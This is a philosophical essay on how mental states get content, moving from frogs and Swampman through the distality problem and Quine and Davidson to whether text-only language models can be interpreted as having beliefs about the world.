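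Neander argues that this content suits the science of vision, in which the brain represents the visible surfaces of objects before it represents what they are good for. Shea objects that such content cannot explain why behaviour fails. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark moving things that it cannot eat, then on Neander's theory it perceives all of them correctly, so we cannot say that it goes hungry because it misrepresents them. Part of the difference between them is that Neander is trying to explain how the animal picks out its prey, while Shea is trying to explain why its behaviour succeeds or fails.

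On Shea's theory, a state's content depends on what the whole animal achieves. Shea calls an outcome a task function if the animal can produce it from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if it has become stable through natural selection, learning or its contribution to the animal's own survival. Catching a fly at a particular place is one of a frog's task functions. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains this success.

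Shea says that the frog's state represents something "flyish", and accepts that there is no more precise answer. "Small dark thing" is a poor candidate, since catching such things helped frogs only when the things were food. "Something that promotes survival" just restates the success. "Something worth eating" is too broad, because frogs use other states to catch other prey, and this label would miss what is distinctive about each. "Fly" is too specific, because nothing in such a simple system separates flies from nutritious flying objects in general.

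Manolo Martínez prefers the content "fly", because the natural kind explains why being small, dark, mobile and nutritious go together. Shea replies with the example of a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The plants explain why the sights and smells that guide the frog go together. Yet the eggs would do just as well in a pool somewhere else, so the frog's state seems to be about water.

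These contents imply different verdicts about when the frog is wrong:

| The frog snaps at | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Flyish" | "Fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark pellet | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A small edible beetle in flight | Right | Right | Unsettled | Wrong |
| A large hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Intuition is a poor basis for choosing between the columns, because we have no special insight into what a frog's cells represent, and the theories partly serve different purposes. Neander's theory has an advantage for Williams's purposes. On her theory, Sally perceives something red and round, and interpretation is left to explain how she comes to believe that it is a tomato. Shea's theory may give a similar result for Sally, because the human visual system uses information about colour and shape for many tasks, and Shea thinks that systems of this kind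 represent such features.

### Swampman

All four theories rely on history, which leads to a strange result. In a thought experiment from 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so at first none of his states has a selected function. If content requires such a function, he has no beliefs about Davidson's friends and does not see them, at least not in a way that could be accurate or inaccurate.

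Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman may be wrong. In 1700 people could imagine water that was not H₂O, although there could be no such thing. Perhaps a Swampman with thoughts is impossible in the same way, because thoughts depend on the right history. Shea finds this reply insufficient, because attributing ordinary beliefs to Swampman would let us predict his behaviour correctly, so we need to know why content should depend on history at all.

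To explain why, Shea imagines a much simpler system, Catcher, which also comes into existence by chance and reliably catches moving objects. Another, Misser, just as reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If a random change made Catcher behave like Misser, its present dispositions would not settle whether it had started to misjudge where the objects are or had become good at something else. If it had learned to catch because catching brought some benefit, we could say that it was now failing. Without any history, there is no success or failure, and so nothing for content to explain.

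Shea's answer also makes the result less strange, since a chance duplicate would begin to acquire content as soon as it started learning from its surroundings. This answer is more convincing for Catcher than for Swampman, who seems to have aims of his own from the start. Shea applies the theory only to simpler representations, and allows that a person's conscious thoughts might have content without any history.

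### Does experience have content of its own?

Pautz uses conscious experience to argue that Neander's theory cannot give Williams everything he needs. When Sally looks at a tomato, it appears to her that something reddish and round is there. Pautz thinks this content is inseparable from what the experience is like. He also thinks that what an experience is like depends only on what happens inside the person, and cites evidence from neuroscience and psychophysics, which studies how sensations vary with stimuli. It follows that an exact duplicate of Sally would have an experience with the same content, whatever the duplicate's history.

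The duplicate would also seem to have a reason to believe that something round is there, because things appear that way to it. Pautz holds that an interpretation of our beliefs can start from these reasons and does not need to appeal to the functions of our perceptual states at this point.

Williams imagines a duplicate, Boltzmann-Sally, that forms by a fluke in a world with no other living things. He grants for the sake of argument that her experience is just like Sally's, but denies that it has any content or gives her reason to believe anything. He draws on Alvin Plantinga's view that perception gives us reasons only as part of a cognitive system that works properly and has the purpose of producing true beliefs. Nothing in Boltzmann-Sally has a purpose. Williams admits that it takes effort not to attribute content to her, but it takes just as much effort not to think that her reddish experience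 is supposed to occur when something red is present. If we are wrong about what her experience is supposed to do, we could easily be wrong that it has content.

This makes Williams's position consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that for something to appear red and round just is for an experience to be about something red and round. Williams has no theory of consciousness to offer in reply, though he could say that experience is internal and has no content by itself, or that what an experience is like depends partly on the outside world. Pautz's view also has a gap. The usual attempts to explain representation in physical terms appeal to a creature's relations to its environment, so they cannot explain content that depends only on what is inside the creature. Pautz suggests that a brain state might give rise to such content even if no general definition explains how.

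Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that objects might not have the colours we experience them as having. Our experiences would then be wrong in the same way every time, and theories like Dretske's and Millikan's also have trouble allowing for this. They can explain a reliable error that begins after a function is in place, such as a guided missile always landing a kilometre north of its target because it misrepresents its own position. They have a harder time explaining an error that was there from the beginning, because they base the standard of correctness on what the state responded to, or helped with, in the past.

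### What a machine would need

Suppose engineers train a car's camera system and brakes together so that the car stops for pedestrians, and one day it stops for a cardboard cutout of a person. On Neander's theory, the camera system's state may well be correct, if training favoured the system for responding to a certain shape. On Millikan's theory, the state is probably wrong, because stopping was useful when there were people in the road. Millikan also requires that one part produces the state and another uses it, and that selection or learning has fitted the two parts to work together. Dretske's later theory requires that learning kept the state because of something it indicated. Applying any of these theories to the car assumes that training can supply functions of the right kind.

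Shea explicitly includes artefacts, and allows their functions to come from a designer as well as from learning. He does not require a separate consumer, which makes his theory easier to apply to networks whose parts interact in complicated ways. But he would probably not count the rain sensor on the roof in Lagos. It produces one output in response to one kind of input, and we can explain everything it does by following the current from the plate to the recording. Shea says much the same about a rifle, in which a firing pin connects the trigger to the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the movement of a finger adds nothing to the explanation. Tyler Burge has argued that teleosemantic theories generally require too little for representation, since they attribute representations even to bacteria and plants.

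The AI equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but on a purely historical theory its states would at first have no content. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different. Its weights match the original's because someone copied them, so its states plausibly share the original's history.

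A machine would have to be conscious to have the kind of content that Pautz describes, and no amount of training would be enough unless it produced experience. His argument allows that an unconscious machine could have states whose content comes from their functions. But if only experience can provide the reasons that perception gives for belief, those states could not play the role in radical interpretation that Sally's view of the tomato does.

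## Why the distant object and not the signal at the sensor?

The main theories of function differ on whether a frog's perceptual state is about a fly, food or a small dark thing, but all of these are at a distance from the frog. The frog can respond to them only because light from them reaches its retina, so its state also responds to the light. Why isn't the state about the light, or about the pattern of activity in the retina? Philosophers call this the distality problem. It arises for every state that responds to something at a distance, because a signal always connects the two.

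People perceive distant things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not a stream of reflected light. Otherwise they would not try to walk over and sit on it. Williams's version of radical interpretation starts from such perceptions, so it too needs an explanation of why they represent the object and not the light.

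### Information favours the signal

Let D be whether it is raining, P whether the light at a person's eye has the pattern that rain usually produces, and S whether the person is in the state that usually follows. The causal chain is

D → P → S.

Mutual information, written I(S;D), measures how much we learn about D by learning S. We can divide what S tells us about D and P together in two ways:

I(S;P) + I(S;D | P) = I(S;D) + I(S;P | D).

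The term I(S;D | P) is what S tells us about the rain if we already know about the light. It is zero, because the rain affects the state only through the light. The last term cannot be negative, so

I(S;D) ≤ I(S;P).

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The state can never carry more information about the rain than about the light.

Suppose the light matches the rain 90% of the time and the state matches the light 95% of the time, with errors that are independent and equally likely in both directions. The state matches the rain when both links are right, and also when both are wrong, because two errors cancel out:

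0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

So the state matches the light 95% of the time but the rain only 86% of the time. If the chance of rain is 50%, the state carries about 0.71 bits of information about the light and 0.42 about the rain. Better eyesight would narrow this gap but could not reverse it.

This is a serious problem for theories on which a state represents whatever it statistically depends on most strongly. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give the example of a brain region that responds to faces. The region's activity normally depends even more strongly on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays visual signals, so these theories imply that the region represents the thalamus. Chris Eliasmith, who defends a theory of this type, excludes causes that are linked to the state by a computation inside the system. But the state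 could still represent the light outside the eye, and the restriction also excludes cases in which one brain state does represent another.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight simple theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Only one of the simple theories favours the distant cause. On that theory, a state represents whatever is most probable given the state. In one of their examples, a cause in the middle of the chain has a probability of about 0.68 given the state, compared with 0.63 for the cause nearest the state. This is possible because the middle cause is more common to begin with. But the theory doesn't solve the disjunction problem, and none of the 248 theories both solves that problem and favours the distant cause. Roche and Sober found a more contrived measure that does both, but it fails when they make the test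 for the disjunction problem slightly stricter.

### Many signals, one state

The calculation about rain treats the signal as a single pattern, but the same object can produce very different signals. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses this to argue that perception is about objects. A toad's visual system responds in the same way to a worm-like object one centimetre high whether its image covers 2° of the toad's visual field or 32°. These angles put the object about 29 centimetres away in the first case and less than two in the second. The object is present each time, even though the retinal pattern changes. Psychologists call this ability to track a stable property through changing signals perceptual constancy. Schulte concludes that the system has the function of responding to the object and not to any particular retinal pattern.

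An opponent can reply that the state represents a long disjunction of the retinal patterns that produce it. Schulte rules this out by requiring a state to represent the most natural, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, agrees with the result but thinks the requirement is ad hoc.

Garson prefers Fred Dretske's 1986 answer. A kangaroo rat might detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound and be able to learn new signs of them, such as a smell. On any given day, only certain signals will produce its snake state, but the list can always grow. Garson therefore argues that the rat's perceptual system does not have the function of responding to any fixed list of signals. However many signals the rat learns, they all have the snake in common.

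Dretske's answer makes the opponent's list of signals harder to defend. But learning might give the state a new function each time it adds a signal, and the list would then be complete at every moment. The answer also doesn't help with animals that cannot learn new signs, although their innate perceptual systems seem to represent distant things too.

In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar argues that the opponent may not need a list. A simple visual system might treat the brightest area in view as white. It might have in view a white surface, which reflects all the light that falls on it, and a grey one, which reflects half.

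| Light falling on the white and grey surfaces | Light reaching the eye from each | How the surfaces look |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | White and grey |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | White and grey |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | Grey and white |

The system has constancy, because the white surface still looks white when the light dims from 6 to 3. Less light from it reaches the eye, but its part of the signal is still the brightest. When the light is uneven, the system relies on which part is brightest and gets the colours wrong. The state could therefore represent a relation within the signal. The surface's colour is not obviously a more natural property, since it also depends on relations, such as those between the energy levels of electrons.

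I think Balthazar's point applies well beyond this example. If a system always responds in the same way to a given signal, all the signals that produce a certain state share some property, even if it is only that they pass the system's internal test. The state will match that property perfectly. So although constancy shows that a state is not about one particular pattern of light, it cannot by itself show that the state is about the world.

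### What the response is for

Neander accepts that a visual system has the function of responding to light as well as to objects. But selection favoured responses to light because they were a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. On her theory, this asymmetry makes the object the content. It also rules out the long list and Balthazar's relation as contents, since responding to these was likewise only a means of responding to objects.

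Schulte objects that Neander's rule can place the content too far from the eye. Suppose some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolve to snap only at red ones because toads need potassium. The toads then respond to potassium by responding to red, so Neander's rule implies that they perceive potassium, although she holds that perception represents visible properties. Schulte would choose the nearest of the equally natural causes, which is the red speck. Garson replies that redness and potassium both belong to the insect, so the case is about which of its properties the toad represents, not whether it represents a distant object. This seems right, so the example does not undermine Neander's answer to the distality problem, though it does show that she needs something more to get the contents she wants.

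The toad's responses to light were a means of responding to worms, even though it cannot do one without the other. The natural explanation is that toads needed worms. Millikan's theory ties content to what the user of a state needs. Light on the retina does not feed a toad, so on this theory the state is about food.

We can test this by changing one link at a time. If a decoy sends the same light to the toad's eye as a worm would, the toad snaps but gets nothing to eat. If a worm produces the same internal state through a different pattern of light, the toad still gets its meal. The toad's success therefore depends on the worm, not the signal. The long list of signals also fails this test, because the decoy produces a signal on the list. Shea likewise selects a condition by how directly it explains success, not by how few steps separate it from the internal state.

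A toad also needs oxygen and gravity to catch a worm. If the state represented everything its user needs, it would represent those too. One reply is to count only conditions specific to the state, which excludes oxygen because there is just as much of it when the state is absent.

### Quine and Davidson

A parallel dispute arose in the theory of interpretation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine defined the "stimulus meaning" of such a sentence by the patterns of stimulation at the speaker's sense organs that would lead the speaker to agree or disagree with it. *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (Vilardo, 2025) connects this definition with Quine's rejection of meanings as entities between words and things. For Quine, words have meaning only through their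 use in sentences that speakers learn to connect with stimulation.

Davidson preferred to tie meaning to the rabbit. He imagined a speaker whose nerves respond to a warthog exactly as ours respond to a rabbit, and who says "Gavagai" whenever a warthog passes. Under Quine's definition, we should translate this as "There's a rabbit". The speaker would then be wrong every time, although it seems much more sensible to translate "Gavagai" as "There's a warthog". Davidson argued that Quine's view invites scepticism because we could all be in this speaker's position. If stimulation determines what our sentences mean, most of our beliefs could be false, because a world very different from the one we describe could stimulate us in the same way. If the usual causes of our simplest sentences determine their meaning instead, we cannot be mostly wrong about those causes.

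According to *Davidson's Criticism of the proximal theory of meaning*, this argument against Quine's early view is unsound, but the view has a consequence that is just as bad: whether "Snow is white" is true would depend entirely on the speaker and not on snow. This seems a better objection, because a sceptic could accept that most of our beliefs might be false, but it is hard to accept that the truth of "Snow is white" has nothing to do with snow.

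Quine answered by separating evidence from translation. He wanted to explain how people get from stimulation to a scientific theory of the world, and he thought an account that began with rabbits would assume part of what it had to explain, so he kept stimulation as the starting point for evidence. Davidson disagreed even about this. According to *Davidson and Quine's empiricism*, he denied that stimulation could justify accepting a sentence, even if it caused someone to accept it.

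Translation was a different matter, partly because no two people share nerve endings, or even have exactly matching ones. Quine later suggested that natural selection had led people to group stimulations in similar ways, so that they tend to agree about what they see. Quine (2000), in *Quine’s Responses*, says that the linguist should focus on the distant scene shared with the speaker, "where minds meet", as a mother does when she helps her child learn to talk. This brings Quine close to Davidson about what people talk about, though they still disagree about what evidence is.

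### Two observers

Davidson's account of how distant causes determine meaning is called triangulation. He argued that nothing about a creature considered alone determines whether it is responding to a table, the light from the table or its own nerve endings. When a child and a parent both respond to the table and to each other's responses, we can trace the two causal chains back to the table, where they meet. Their interaction also gives them a reason to distinguish how things seem from how they are, because one may say "table" when the other does not.

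To extend the earlier calculation, suppose a child and a parent watch the same rain, each with a 90% link from rain to light and a 95% link from light to state, and all the errors are independent. The child's state matches the light at the parent's eye only 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 78.8% of the time.

| Possible object | Match with the child's state | Match with the parent's state |
|---|---|---|
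| The rain | 86% | 86% |
| The light at the child's eye | 95% | 78.8% |
| The light at the parent's eye | 78.8% | 95% |

Each person's state best matches the light at their own eye, but of the causes they share, the rain best matches both states. Causes further back, such as the weather system that brought the rain, are also shared, but they match less well because each imperfect link in the causal chain weakens the match.

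Even here, information does not rule out every rival, because the two light signals together carry at least as much information about the two states as the rain does. Davidson can reply that the child and the parent need something they can both notice and point to, and neither can observe the light at the other's eye. A harder case is two people watching a football match on the same television. The nearest cause they share is the screen, but they are talking about the match, which they can do because they already know what television is for. So the nearest shared cause is not always what people mean.

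### Two tests for a machine

These arguments suggest two tests for whether a machine's state is about an object beyond its sensors. Very different inputs should produce the same state, and the machine's success in using that state should depend on the object.

Suppose a machine closes a skylight when it rains. It passes the first test if camera images by day and microphone sounds at night produce the same internal state, and that state closes the skylight. Shea asks for something similar when he requires an outcome to be robust. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature does not. The machine's history must also include varied signals. Balthazar points out that if an object had always produced the same signal while a visual system was evolving, the system's untested ability to cope with other signals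 would not help give it the function of responding to the object. By the same reasoning, a machine trained only on one camera in constant light would not pass merely because it later coped with other conditions.

The second test matters more, because even varied signals have something in common that a state could represent instead of the object. The machine passes if engineers adjust it according to whether the floor stays dry, because a recording of rain can make it close the skylight but only real rain makes closing it useful. If the engineers instead adjust it to agree with a water sensor on the roof, closing the skylight counts as a success whenever the sensor is wet, even if the water came from a hose. Training would then give the machine's state the function of tracking the sensor, and the state would be about rain only if something else made it so.

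## Can a system that only reads text be interpreted as thinking about the world?

Real rain could affect the skylight machine through its camera and microphone, but it can affect a text-only model only through what people write. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding) that no text-only system can learn what words mean.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

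Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion, the octopus can send "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similarly worded messages. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks she has. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it cannot connect "stick" or "bear" with anything on the island.

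Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they take those intentions to be about something outside language. The octopus has observed only the expressions, so it cannot learn what speakers intend by them, however many messages it reads. If A is satisfied with the reply about her catapult, it is because she assumes a person sent it and works out a meaning for it herself.

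Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In five attempts it never completed "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that this sum was beyond any model trained only to predict text. They were wrong about what models would be able to do, since current models give sensible advice about bears and do much harder sums. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how models also write and debug software across many files, trying again when a plan fails.

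The general argument partly survives. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from more than bare text, such as programs paired with tests of their output, and post-training also gives today's models more than bare text. More importantly, an octopus that gave perfect advice might still have states about the word "bear" and none about bears. But we can no longer point to bad advice as a sign that something is missing, and good advice is behaviour that an interpreter can try to make sense of.

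### Evidence and action

To extend Williams's version of radical interpretation to a text-only model, a step Williams does not take, we have to decide what plays the roles that seeing and picking the tomato played for Sally.

The closest thing the model has to seeing is a state that responds to a token. If training gave the state this function, its content is something like "the word 'raining' occurs here". We cannot start by interpreting the state as meaning that it is raining, or that somebody says so, because the model would have evidence for either only if it already took the sentence to mean that it is raining.

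It is less clear whether the pre-training text counts as evidence. Perhaps it does, because the model has read it, in which case the model has far more evidence of this kind than any person. Or perhaps pre-training is more like evolution, which shaped Sally's visual system but is not something she observed. The model's evidence would then be only the text in the current conversation. Lewis's principle of charity is compatible with both views, since it tells us to interpret a system in light of its training as well as its evidence.

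We can count the model's reply as its action, even though other software picks each token. The action's content is that certain words should appear, just as Sally's decision was to move her hand in a certain direction. Whether the model is also advising somebody depends on the beliefs and desires we attribute to it.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider a theory in Davidson's style, on which meaning depends on what best mediates rationally between perception and action. They tentatively suggest that if AI systems lack both, data input could replace perception and data output could replace action. They also warn that it might be impossible to interpret a system that has nothing like desires.

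Cappelen and Dever also consider a more radical possibility, that an AI system's outputs get their content in a way that human sentences never do. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, was trained on web pages from an archive called Common Crawl. What it means by "snow is white" might depend on how the archive's software extracts and stores text. But not just any fact about a system can determine content. If someone claimed that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing because of where its quartz crystals are, we could object that the position of crystals does not seem like something that could make a statement true in some situations and false in others. Cappelen and Dever therefore suggest asking what content is for. One answer is that it lets us assess whether a system's actions and changes of state are rational, and a proposed source of content should make that assessment possible.

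Data input and output do better than crystals by this standard, because we can ask whether an output is a reasonable response to an input. But Sally's evidence includes the tomato she perceives, while the model's evidence includes only the data it receives, so we need some other reason to attribute thoughts about tomatoes to the model.

### About words or about rain?

Suppose a user types, "It's raining in Lagos and I have to walk to work. What should I take?", and the model replies, "An umbrella." We could interpret the reply as being only about words, only about the world, or about both.

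| Interpretation | Belief | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | "Umbrella" fits this text best | To produce text that fits |
| World-level | An umbrella will keep the user dry | That the user stays dry |
| Mixed | An umbrella will keep the user dry, so "umbrella" fits best | To produce text that fits |

Suppose that on the token-level interpretation, the model is 90% confident that "umbrella" fits and 10% confident that "sunglasses" does, and it assigns a value of 10 to a fitting reply. Then "umbrella" has an expected value of 9 and "sunglasses" has an expected value of 1. On the world-level interpretation, we can give the model the same confidence about what the user needs and the same value for meeting that need, so the expected values are the same.

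We can do this for any conversation. Let V(r, t) be the expected value of giving reply r to text t on the world-level interpretation. We can instead attribute to the model the belief that r has a score of V(r, t) as a reply to t, and the desire to give the reply with the highest score. The model would choose the same reply to any given text on either interpretation. Structural rationality therefore cannot settle whether the model has beliefs about anything beyond text, just as it could not settle whether Karl believed in a world beyond his bubble.

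Davidson's method interprets sentences by looking at when a speaker holds them true, which seems to favour taking the model's sentences to be about words rather than the world. A person usually agrees that it is raining when it rains, but the model agrees when earlier text reports rain, whatever the weather. Davidson's appeal to shared causes does not obviously support an interpretation in terms of the world, since the nearest cause that the user and the model share is the conversation.

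Lewis's preference for natural properties might favour attributing beliefs about rain, which is probably easier to define in physical terms than an English word. But we already had to attribute evidence about words to the model, so it is unclear why we should hesitate to attribute beliefs about words as well.

### From text to what produces it

That leaves substantive rationality, which includes drawing sensible conclusions from evidence. What should a reasonable thinker conclude if all its evidence consists of text?

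Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the objection that text-only models lack sensory grounding. They point out that causal theories of content need not require direct contact. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes states in the model. A barometer can represent a storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages it reads, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They have no firm view on whether the octopus in the story represents the catapult.

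Their suggestion about hypotheses fits well with Williams's theory, although combining the two goes beyond what they argue. Suppose the model's evidence includes three reports a day about Lagos, each of which contains either "rain" or "dry". If the words were independent and equally likely, all three reports would agree on 25% of days. If instead each day has some hidden condition that each report independently gets right 90% of the time, they would agree on

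0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%

of days. Ten days of agreement in a row would be about 45,000 times likelier on the second hypothesis, since (0.73/0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 45,000. A reasonable thinker would conclude that something explains why the reports agree. The token-level interpretation gives the model beliefs about patterns in text but none about why the patterns exist, so it makes the model less reasonable.

This points to something beyond the text, but not specifically to rain, because the hidden condition could also be an order from an editor. More text narrows the options, since "rain" also goes with "flooded", "puddle" and "match abandoned", but the model's information about floods and puddles also comes only from text. The model could still think about rain by description, as whatever usually makes people write "rain". Because that is rain, the thought that this condition holds in Lagos would be false on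 a dry day there. But the model would need concepts of causes and of people who write, and these would have to get their content in some other way, perhaps from the inferences the model makes with them.

Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no way to test its hypotheses about what the speakers intend. This seems too strong, because the octopus can predict the next message and see whether it was right, and once it has cut the cable it can ask speaker A questions.

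A more serious worry is that this reasoning could give content to almost anything. A thermostat would be more reasonable if it had a theory of heat, but nothing it does suggests that it has one. An interpretation has to fit a system's behaviour before we consider how reasonable it makes the system. So we should check whether the model treats the reports as effects of a hidden condition. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely beforehand, and each reporter is right 90% of the time. Three independent reports of rain make rain 99.9% likely, but if two of the reporters copied the third, rain is only 90% likely. A model that believes in a cause behind the reports should become less confident when it learns about the copying. We can adjust the scores to make the token-level interpretation fit this too, but under that interpretation the model has no reason to become less confident.

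There is some evidence that networks can learn about hidden causes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The arrangement of the networks' internal states matched the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the hidden states. This makes it more plausible that a model can do more than list patterns. But the arrangement would fit any process with the same structure, so we can't tell from it which process the network represents.

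We also have to attribute desires. Williams counts being moral as part of being rational, which seems to favour the world-level interpretation, since it has the model caring whether the user gets wet. But it would be strange to attribute kindness to a system because kindness would make it better. The mixed interpretation, on which the model has beliefs about the world but desires only about text, is more plausible, at least for a base model. Goldstein and Levinstein note that representing physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Beliefs about rain could similarly help it satisfy a desire that was only about text.

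### Is writing enough for belief?

All of this assumes that the model has beliefs. Radical interpreters attribute beliefs and desires together, because a belief explains an action only in combination with a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein see no problem in principle with actions that consist of text, since a person who could act only by writing could clearly have beliefs.

They cite a study of economic games, including one in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the player who accepts or refuses. Coding agents are stronger evidence, because they break a task into parts, test the results and revise their plans. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that if a system has beliefs when attributing them best explains its behaviour, then the way models use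 newly coined names is evidence that models have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main doubt is about stability. Slightly rewording a request can make a model behave very differently. Its behaviour reflects pre-training, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. An agent also gets its goals from the user, and if it has no memory of earlier sessions, it doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs.

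They consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the conversations, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. They think the question remains open.

The replies have different consequences for content. If each conversation creates a new agent, that agent may have little evidence beyond the conversation, which is a poor basis for inferring what the world is like. If there is one agent that wants to please its users, then at least one of its desires is about people and not only about text. If neither reply works, radical interpretation gives the model no beliefs. Its internal states could still have content on some other theory, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have robust internal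 representations, whether or not they have beliefs.

### Looking inside the model

Since the model's behaviour fits both interpretations, we might look at how the model produces it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) distinguishes three kinds of radical interpretation by the facts they start from. Davidson's starts from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. Chalmers adds "computational" interpretation, which starts from an AI system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis imagined an investigator who knew all the physical facts, but engineers can actually know nearly all the computational facts about a model.

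Chalmers wants to use these facts to find out a system's attitudes to whole propositions. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be part of a goal of killing humans or of not killing them. Ideally, researchers could keep a log of a system's thoughts. An entry might record that the system's goal is to win a game of chess and that it is 80% confident that a certain move will win.

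An experiment that Chalmers discusses shows how evidence from inside a model could help decide whether its states are about words or about the world. Researchers found a middle layer in the language model GPT-J that was especially important to its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they altered the layer so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This suggests that it used one state about the tower's location for several purposes, rather than just a rule about which word follows "The Eiffel Tower is in". But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the state seems to have depended more on particular wordings than a belief about the tower should. GPT-J is old and fairly small, and the result may not hold for current models.

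Evidence from inside a model can also fail to settle what its states represent. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that states that seem to mark sentences as true might instead mark them as widely believed by experts, since the two labels apply to many of the same sentences. It is also hard to tell from such a state whether the model believes a sentence or only accepts it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Someone may accept different things when the stakes change, but their beliefs should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers also need to study the model's behaviour in many contexts.

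### Does the interpreter decide?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the more general objection that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, even if we require ideal rationality. The contents of a log of a system's thoughts would then depend on choices the interpreter had already made, and the method would risk becoming an "interpreter-relative heuristic". The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to content or find a justification for stricter constraints.

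The umbrella example supports the objection if structural rationality is the only constraint on interpretation. Substantive rationality is a stricter constraint, and it favours beliefs about hidden causes over beliefs about patterns alone. But applying it requires a standard for what is reasonable for a language model to believe. Lewis's standard is what we would believe with the same evidence and training, and nobody has had training like a language model's. If we choose a standard because it gives familiar results, the model's content depends on us. Williams's approach can avoid this only if what makes an explanation good is the same for every thinker. Even then, some interpretations might be equally good. Where they disagreed, Lewis's view implies that there would be no fact about what the model believes, which is different from saying that the interpreter decides.

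Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, makes the weaker claim that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". DeVita explains in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it does. DeVita finds explanations that appeal to quasi-beliefs hollow. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. We can attribute quasi-beliefs to a model without deciding whether it has a mind, but this does not settle what its states are about. For example, the reply "An umbrella" fits a quasi-belief about rain and a quasi-belief about the word "rain" equally well.

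## Can patterns in text fix what a state is about?

The reply "An umbrella" is consistent with beliefs about rain and with beliefs about the word "rain", so a text-only model's behaviour does not show which it has. We could look instead at how the model's internal states relate to one another. Those relations come from patterns in a vast amount of text, much of which people wrote in response to the world. If the patterns match the structure of the world closely enough, a state might be about rain because of how it relates to the model's other states, without anything like perception.

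### Words and their neighbours

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. This is now called the distributional hypothesis, and language models depend on it. A simple way to use it is to count how often a word occurs near certain other words. These counts are invented:

| Word | Near "umbrella" | Near "wet" | Near "orchestra" |
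|---|---|---|---|
| "drizzle" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "rain" | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| "trumpet" | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Each row is a vector, and we can compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "drizzle" and "rain" the result is 59 / (5 × 12.1) ≈ 0.98. For "drizzle" and "trumpet" it is 3 / (5 × 7.1) ≈ 0.08. Word vectors used in practice have hundreds of entries and are usually learned by an algorithm, but the principle is the same. Vectors like these are static, which means they stay the same in every sentence, unlike those in a language model's later layers.

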